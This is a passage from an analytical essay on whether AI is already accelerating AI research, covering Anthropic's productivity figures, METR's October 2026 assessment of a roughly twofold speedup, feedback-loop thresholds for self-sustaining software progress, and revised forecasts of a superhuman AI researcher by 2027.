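A company could also move compute from customers to research, a possibility Lambert raised in 2025. Anthropic would now gain little from this. Serving customers took $2.4 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, and research probably took between $6 billion and $9 billion, so moving all of it would have increased research compute by about a third. If AI did all the research, the extra chips could both run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, but research effort would still rise by only about a third.

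The company would have lost $16.3 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for every dollar's worth of compute it moved to research. Investors who had paid for a fast-growing business would probably stop funding it, and customers might not return. A smaller shift would cost less per dollar of compute, because the company could start with the customers who pay least for the compute they use. A company with many free users could move more compute at a lower cost, though it would lose some future subscribers.

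Such a trade might make sense during an explosion, when being a few months ahead could be worth more than a year's sales. But the company could increase its research compute this way only once, because the customers would then be gone.

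## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by enough?

A company deciding whether to move compute from customers to research needs to know how much its AI adds to that research. Until recently, outsiders could only guess, but companies have begun to publish figures, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic this autumn. There is now fairly good evidence that AI has sped up progress, but it is much less clear that the effect is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace would keep rising without more staff or chips.

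### What companies report about their own productivity

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March, it surveyed 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

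Redwood Research explains that for a real fourfold gain, AI help would have to be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including time spent in meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

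A controlled trial would be more reliable, but trials have become hard to run. In the first half of 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. It began a larger trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the new data. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed people who benefit a lot from it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

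Anthropic also tests its models on parts of AI research. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance, and choosing them is the part of research that skeptics expect to be hardest for AI.

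Another test comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real session with Claude, and had various models propose a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the proposals. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. This suggests that the models are improving, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could be improved on.

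Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Skeptics would expect that kind of failure, based on their argument about large experiments.

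OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it may still be low.

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Counting discoveries avoids relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. But AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, so public records can easily miss the algorithms that matter most to this debate.

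### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens for the work.

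METR mainly used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
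| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval in the first. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of difficulty among the benchmark tasks, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

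METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later growth look more dramatic. But METR could see scores for unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

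METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This means software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose hardware and software each contributed half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assumed. If hardware kept contributing at its old rate, software would have had to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

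The share of the change due to AI is harder to estimate. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had been important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. If METR's guess is right, AI alone has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast and, under the same half-and-half assumption, software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

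In an interview, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try far more of them with AI. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

If staff were in fact 12 times as productive, that would support the skeptics. In Davidson's production function with equal weights, a twelvefold rise in labor that makes software progress 2.4 times as fast implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Research on fixed compute could then never go more than four times as fast. If staff were only four times as productive, the same speedup would imply an elasticity above 1 and no ceiling. So the more researchers overstate their productivity gains, the weaker the evidence that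 compute limits their progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to test the unreleased models.

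Some of Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

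### How strong does the feedback need to be?

Twice the old pace is a large change, but it doesn't tell us whether the pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for that by multiplying the strengths of the three steps in the software loop. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort × response of capability > 1.

The return to research is r in the argument for a software-only explosion. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. The response of research effort is how much effort rises when a model scores one ECI point higher. The response of capability is how many ECI points a model gains from a given improvement in algorithms.

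Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments, and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. To find its growth rate, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of these inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. They had the following data:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Triples each year | Ho's 2024 study of pretraining |
| Staff | About triples each year | Epoch AI's company data, and Whitfill and Wu |
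| Compute for experiments | About triples each year | Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI chips |
| Inference compute for research | No separate figure | Almost no public data |
| Response of capability | 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold rise in compute | Epoch AI's data on models |

Efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return to research is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The last row describes the effect of more training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues found gains that depend on scale, which makes this assumption doubtful.

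With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the condition becomes

response of research effort > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

So each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At the threshold, those points double research effort, which eventually doubles efficiency again.

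Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much effort each point adds, so they made a rough estimate from the Mythos survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the average gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

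This is well below 15%, and they concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The figure for algorithmic progress is the lowest of Ho's three estimates. If research effort still triples each year, his later figure of 6 times a year raises the return to research to ln 6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.6, and his latest figure of 10 raises it to about 2.1. The threshold falls in proportion:

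| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength with a fourfold gain in all research effort | Loop strength with a fourfold gain in labor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 6 times | 9% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Loop strength is the product of the three terms in the condition, and a value above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself. The survey figure falls just short of the threshold if progress is 6 times a year and exceeds it if progress is 10 times a year. So if AI really made research four times as productive, the calculation can't rule out that the loop was already strong enough.

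The survey asked about people's own output, and the last column corrects for this. If labor contributes a third of research effort, in line with its share of development costs, quadrupling it raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. None of the loops then comes near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues mention this problem but don't correct for it, so their 9% favors the side that expects an explosion.

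Other choices also make their result too favorable to an explosion. For example, they used growth in the world's chips as a stand-in for growth in experimental compute, but the leading developers' compute has grown about fourfold a year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, this correction raises the threshold from 15% to about 18%.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase could matter more. If inference for research had averaged 5% of research spending while growing that fast, total research effort would have grown almost fivefold a year. Unless algorithmic progress also sped up, the return to research would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 22%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes steady growth, and a hundredfold increase in six months isn't steady. The same caution applies to the later estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved faster because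 companies put in more effort, the return to research may not have risen.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have contributed much more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October. If both figures were right and applied to all research effort, the increase per point would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the two models were less than about seven points apart. If they applied only to labor, the models would have to be less than about two and a half points apart. The two polls asked different questions, so this is only a reason to think that the 9% may be out of date.

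In a note for METR, two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also want companies to publish more data, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and inference.

### A feedback loop can double the pace and still be too weak

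METR's result is consistent with the calibration. Progress has accelerated, probably mostly because of AI, but a loop can speed up progress without being able to sustain the acceleration.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, software progress can respond to AI in several ways. The figures below assume a return to research of 1:

| AI's contribution | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| AI doubles research effort once | Rises at first, then returns to the old rate |
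| Each doubling of efficiency adds half a doubling of research effort | Settles at twice the old rate, as long as staff and compute keep growing as before |
| Each doubling of efficiency adds more than one doubling of research effort | Keeps rising, even if staff and compute stop growing |

In the first case, the extra effort finds new methods faster for a while, but the remaining ideas get harder to find and eventually cancel the gain. In the second, each gain brings a smaller one. If a loop has strength s, the effects add up to a pace of

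1 ÷ (1 − s)

times the old one. With the calibration's strength of 0.56, software progress would eventually go 2.3 times as fast. That is close to the 2.4 implied by METR's estimates, though the match is partly luck, since both numbers depend on rough assumptions. Still, a loop that isn't self-sustaining could produce the whole speedup METR found.

We can't tell from METR's data which of the three cases holds. If the pace is still rising toward its final level, the loop may be stronger than 0.56. Anthropic was hiring quickly and adding compute throughout the period, so nobody has seen what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. In the second case, software progress would start to slow if they did.

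### Is the loop five times too weak, or a few months from full automation?

Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which easily gives a number of that size. For example, the labor-only correction above makes the loop about five times too weak.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending to estimate how much each extra ECI point increases research effort. They cite data that imply a point is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the gain in total research effort. If the share is a tenth, each point adds 1.5–3%, which is 5 to 10 times below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, inference would have to take at least half of research spending. The answer could change quickly. If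 OpenAI's spending on inference rose along with its use of compute, the loop at OpenAI became up to a hundred times stronger in six months, from a very low starting point. Another hundredfold increase is impossible, because inference's share of spending would exceed 100%.

METR's assessment, published five weeks later, counts against Naam's argument that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration. More importantly, it conflicts with his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. A loop 5 times too weak has a strength of 0.2 and would eventually make software progress only 1.25 times as fast, and one 10 times too weak would make it 1.11 times as fast. If AI has made software progress more than twice as fast, either the loop is stronger than Naam thought or Anthropic is getting a temporary boost from a sudden jump in productivity. Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that better data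 were needed.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, brought its forecasts forward sharply in November, mainly because of METR's assessment (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). As recently as August, it had reported only slightly shorter forecasts (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The November forecasters all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

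Their starting point is the 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on which research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
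| Extend the growing gain in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's recent record. The February date is the least convincing. Even the most aggressive version of the model behind it had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November, so the runs that matched the speedup are unusual outputs of a model that had just failed. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the predicted date later. Lifland and colleagues examined why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

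The forecasts also depend on which of METR's estimates is right. With all developers included, progress was 1.4 times as fast, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The speedup would then be roughly at the top of the range predicted by Greenblatt, who is well informed, and forecasters would have much less reason to change their dates.

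But the case for 2027 doesn't depend on a self-sustaining acceleration today. Several of the methods extend recent trends and assume no further speedup from automation. AI could therefore take over research in 2027 even if the loop is still below the threshold. The threshold would then become easier to pass, because more efficient software would also mean more AI researchers. Naam's estimate describes a loop in which people still do most of the important work, so it could be correct for 2026 without being a good guide to a fully automated company.

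In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and cites METR's assessment as part of the evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If AECI scores track effective compute, Anthropic has already achieved much of that speedup.

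### Could the gains stay narrow?

These estimates mostly measure tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so they may reflect the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, not the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy.

Broad capabilities would speed up as well only if they kept benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose the narrow loop is strong enough that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 15% faster. If each doubling also makes further algorithmic progress 19% less useful for broad capabilities, their growth rate is multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93, so they improve more and more slowly even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass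 people at optimizing code, but other work required data that companies didn't have.

The acceleration could also be narrow within AI research itself. Suppose that two equally costly processes make up a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 52 times as efficient, as Mythos Preview did with the small training program, the whole run becomes only

1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 52) ≈ 1.96

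times as efficient. Further work on the same process could never take the total above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making inference faster, and less with the design of new networks.

METR's assessment is partly consistent with this. Its figure of about 2 applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader abilities. Anthropic's staff described early "signs of life" of autonomous work in model training, but METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts without human help.

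Anthropic doubts that the distinction will slow progress much. It argues that big new ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it acquired the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test is some evidence for this, but only for small decisions within a project that a person had already chosen.

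A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is good only at optimizing benchmark scores but in doing so finds an algorithm that lets models learn new skills from very little data, as in Davidson's scenario.
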